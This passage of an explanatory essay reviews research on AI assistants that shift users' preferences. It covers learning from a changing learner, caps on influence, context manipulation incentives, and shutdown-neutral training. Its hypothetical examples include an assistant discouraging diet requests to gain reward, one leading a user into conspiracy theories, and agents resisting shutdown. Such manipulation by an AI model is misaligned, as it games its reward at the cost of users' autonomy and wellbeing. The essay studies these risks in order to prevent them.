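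Edelman and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving real moral assistance or subtly manipulating someone. They also warn that after a long dialogue with a system, it is hard to separate what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They raise this as an objection to storing values as plain text, but it seems to apply equally to a card produced by a chatbot interview. They call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Kanwal and Tran criticise the programme for specifying what coherence between people and institutions should look like without saying how to train a system to produce it.

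### Are reasons more stable than choices?

Collecting people's reasons for their choices would give a system a steadier target only if the reasons change less than the choices. Adults' value priorities seem steadier than their particular choices, but general reasons can be stable because they fit many different choices. Alice could truthfully have said in both March and June that health and pleasure mattered to her. The assistant could not have worked out what to order from that, because the weight she gave each had changed.

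More specific reasons would be more useful but probably less stable. People may also make them up to fit the occasion, as participants did when they explained choices they had never made. A fair test would be to interview the same people twice, a month apart, using different chatbots, and give them the same choices both times. If the cards and their ranking changed less between interviews than people's choices did, that would be a good case for learning from reasons. If the cards stayed similar but their ranking didn't, the method would have identified what people care about but not how they trade one thing against another.

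### Treating the person as someone still learning

Alice may have switched to burgers because she found out something about herself. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward function from behaviour, assumes that people already act more or less optimally. The paper considers someone who doesn't yet, such as a film-service user who tries several genres before she realises she likes thrillers best. She learns how much she enjoys each film, but the system, called the predictor, observes only what she picks.

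They model her in two ways. In one, she is a no-regret learner, which means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is again the shortfall from the best available choices. For example, if her total regret were the square root of the number of films, it would be 10 after 100 films (0.1 per film) and 100 after 10,000 films (0.01 per film).

In the other model, she is a Boltzmann learner. The higher she currently estimates a genre's reward, the more likely she is to pick it, and her estimates approach the truth over time. With two genres and fixed estimates, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule.

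The predictor can work out a no-regret learner's favourite by assuming it is whatever she chose last. She makes few bad choices in the long run, so the predictor does too. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the predictor's total loss is at most one point more than hers.

No method can always recover how much a no-regret learner likes the options she doesn't choose. Suppose there are two genres and she watches only thrillers. She might score thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, or score both at 0.5 and watch thrillers out of habit. She makes the same choices in both cases and has no regret in either. A predictor that guesses the midpoints, 0.75 for thrillers and 0.25 for comedies, will be off by 0.25 on each genre whether she has watched ten films or ten thousand. For the same reason, an assistant that has only seen Alice order salad can't tell how much she would mind a burger if the restaurant had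 nothing else.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because she keeps choosing things she likes less. Suppose she settles into choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If her choices are as noisy as the basic Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the gap in value between thrillers and comedies is the natural logarithm of 60/30, or about 0.7, and between comedies and documentaries it is the logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of a predictor using her choice frequencies this way will, with high probability, shrink as she learns, provided every option keeps a reasonable chance of being chosen. They conjecture that a predictor could achieve a similar guarantee for matching her choice probabilities.

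The result holds only if the predictor is given the noise level of her choices in advance, and only after she has tried every option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues test nothing on human data, and they acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning.

### Why a learner is not a person whose values change

In both models, the true reward function never changes. The user's behaviour changes because she learns more about it. Alice may not fit this description. If she mostly chose salad for fifty days and mostly burgers for the next fifty, the frequency method, like Bradley–Terry, would pool the two periods and estimate that she likes both about equally. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires her estimates to settle on one reward function.

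The simpler method of trusting her last choice would track her changing preferences better. But it would treat the burgers as what she had wanted all along, and the salads as mistakes she made while finding that out. If the assistant had talked her into the change, a method that assumes a fixed reward would mistake the assistant's influence for her learning what she wanted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the learning model suits some changes, such as those caused by better information. They argue that it doesn't suit drift, deliberate commitment to a new way of life, or transformation, because the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones. In practice, a woman who comes to love thrillers may have discovered a taste or acquired one, and her viewing record would look the same either way.

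The predictor in these proofs also only watches. A real film service chooses which films to recommend, so it influences what its users find out about themselves. In 2019, Lawrence Chan and colleagues modeled a machine that assists a person while she learns, in a simpler setting where choices don't affect later situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe those results as concerning how well the machine helps, not what it can learn about her reward function. Combining the two problems would be a useful next step, although it would still leave out people whose reward functions change.

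### Capping the influence

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that assistants will influence people, and try to limit how much. In their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares her with a baseline, meaning how her preferences would have developed under some reference policy. Let D(t) be the distance at time t between her expected preferences under the assistant's policy and her expected preferences under the baseline. The assistant has to satisfy two limits:

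D(t) ≤ δ at every step

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

In the formula, δ limits the total distance from the baseline at each step. This is stricter than Kanwal and Tran's description of δ as the largest permitted shift in a single step. The difference matters if, for example, Alice would choose a burger 30% of the time under the baseline and the assistant raises this by 5 percentage points a week.

| Week | Chance of choosing a burger | Change that week | Distance from baseline | Sum of distances so far |
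|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

A cap of 0.05 on the change each week would permit all of this, and Alice would go from mostly avoiding burgers to mostly eating them in ten weeks. A cap of 0.05 on the distance from the baseline would stop the assistant in the second week. If the only limit were a total budget B of 0.50, the assistant would use it up in the fourth week.

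The total budget has its own drawback, because it counts a shift again every week the shift lasts. A shift of 0.05 that lasts ten weeks uses 0.50 of the budget, the same as a shift of 0.50 that lasts one week. If the assistant helped Alice form a good habit, the habit would keep using up the budget as long as she kept it, and eventually the assistant could stay within the limit only by undoing the habit. A cap on the distance at each step, without a running total, would avoid this.

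The formula also compares expected preferences, so opposite influences can cancel out. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to move Alice to 10% burgers or to 50%. Her expected figure is still 30%, so the measured distance is zero, even though she is certain to change by 20 points. Designers could fix this by averaging each possible outcome's distance from the baseline.

### Who chooses the baseline?

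Kanwal and Tran do not specify a baseline. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. Whoever chooses the baseline has a lot of power over what the cap permits. A company could use the previous version of its assistant as the baseline and let each new version move people by up to 0.05. After ten versions, users could be 0.50 from where they started, even though every version stayed within the cap.

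Using a world without the assistant as the baseline would close that loophole, but Kanwal and Tran point out that it can preserve existing harm. A man who wants help with an addiction is asking to depart sharply from his current course. One answer is to let people set their own limits, so that Alice could allow the assistant to change how she eats but not how she votes. She would have to set these limits before the assistant had much chance to influence them, and she would need someone other than the company to check that the assistant kept to them.

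Checking is difficult because nobody can observe how Alice would have developed under the baseline. A company could withhold the assistant from a random group of users and compare averages. If each person made one choice, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share choosing an option would take roughly 1,300 people in each group, by the rule of thumb for comparing two groups. A large company could easily do this, but the comparison would reveal only the average effect, which could be small even if a few people's preferences had changed completely.

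The proposal also assumes that designers can measure preferences on a scale where equal changes matter equally. A 5-point change in how often Alice eats burgers matters far less than a 5-point change in how often someone would stay with a violent partner, so one cap can't sensibly cover both. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of measure to later work. Their paper is a formal sketch without experiments.

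Some of the other constraints could catch harmful influence that stays under the cap. One forbids the system from increasing the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even slowly. Another requires that the person, looking back with her final preferences, endorse what happened. Bob could pass that test because, once he believed the conspiracy theories, he could be grateful for having been led to them. The rule about factual error therefore protects Bob better, but it doesn't protect Alice if her beliefs about burgers are accurate and only her priorities have changed.

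### Removing the reward for steering

The cap restrains the system but leaves it with a reason to influence people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider removing one such reason by changing what the system optimises. They start with an assistant whose reward function depends on the context, such as the user's current instruction. Alice's ability to change the task whenever she likes doesn't make this assistant safe if it adds up its rewards over all contexts, because it then scores best by spending its time in the contexts with high rewards.

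Suppose an assistant earns 4 points for helping Alice stick to her diet, which is hard and often annoys her, and 9 for ordering her a burger. If five of her next ten requests are about the diet and five are for burgers, it scores 65. If it discourages her from asking about the diet and all ten requests are for burgers, it scores 90. It carries out each request as well as before but gains 25 points because the requests are easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive.

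One proposed remedy is to give the system preferences that are only locally complete. Given a fixed schedule of contexts, such as a diet request on Monday and a burger order on Tuesday, the system ranks all the ways of handling it, so it prefers good diet advice on Monday to bad advice. But it doesn't rank outcomes under one schedule against outcomes under another. It ranks a week in which Alice asks for two burgers neither above nor below a week in which she asks about her diet, so it gains nothing by steering her from one to the other.

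Leaving two schedules unranked is different from scoring them equally. If the assistant scored the two weeks equally, a slightly juicier burger in one would make that week better and give the assistant a reason to steer her toward it. When the weeks are unranked, a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other.

Unlike a myopic objective, this would let the system plan ahead within a schedule. It is unclear whether anyone can build it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how to engineer such preferences at scale. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the nearest experiment, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they would have no reason to resist being switched off. In gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares, the agents came close to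 the best possible scores both for usefulness and for showing no preference between shorter and longer histories. That is a good sign for the general idea, but the experiment varied the length of histories, not the kind of request, and involved no users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that an earlier version of this training method may not work for switching between contexts.

Even if it did work, a system with no preference between contexts would not necessarily leave the choice to Alice. Cullen and colleagues aimed for agents that choose at random among the available lengths. An assistant trained the same way might encourage her diet one week and discourage it the next. This would put no consistent pressure on her, but she might prefer the assistant to stay out of the decision, which would require another rule.

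A deeper limitation is that the context here is Alice's request, and her values can change while her requests stay the same. If she asks for dinner suggestions every evening, the assistant can still raise its ratings by soothing her as it answers. A designer could extend the idea by treating her values as part of the context. The assistant then couldn't rank a future with a relaxed Alice above one with a worried Alice, and it would gain nothing by converting Bob. But this would also remove the reward for protecting people's values, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer a future in which Alice avoids an addiction to one in which she develops it and wants nothing else.

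### Narrower tools and a standard for assistants

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to build systems that do one bounded task and stop. A route planner, for example, has no incentive to influence where its user wants to go next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions suit tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They suggest developers might achieve a lot by combining such tools.

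For an assistant that serves Alice for years, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align it with a standard for what a good assistant does, rather than just its user's current preferences. The people affected would negotiate the standard. It might, for example, require an assistant to remind someone once of a commitment she made and then do as she asks. This rule would stay the same when Alice's priorities changed, and the assistant could not change it by making her easier to please.

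This is the most promising proposal for someone like Alice, because the assistant doesn't need to know which version of her is right. But people do need to agree on the standard, and assistants will influence those people too. So the standard could drift over the years, although a public rule is easier to compare with its earlier versions than a person's values are.

### What a test on users would need

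None of these works tests whether an assistant built on its proposal protects people's values over months of use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer proofs, Kanwal and Tran offer a formal framework, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a set of arguments. Cullen and colleagues studied agents moving around a grid. Klingefjord and colleagues studied real people but did not go on to train a model.

A trial could randomly assign users to an assistant trained on ordinary ratings, an assistant that follows a public standard or a cap on influence, or no assistant, as a baseline. Researchers would measure people's values at the start and again several months later with new questions, and would keep the answers from the assistants. They would question some members of each group only at the end, in case the first questions changed people's values.
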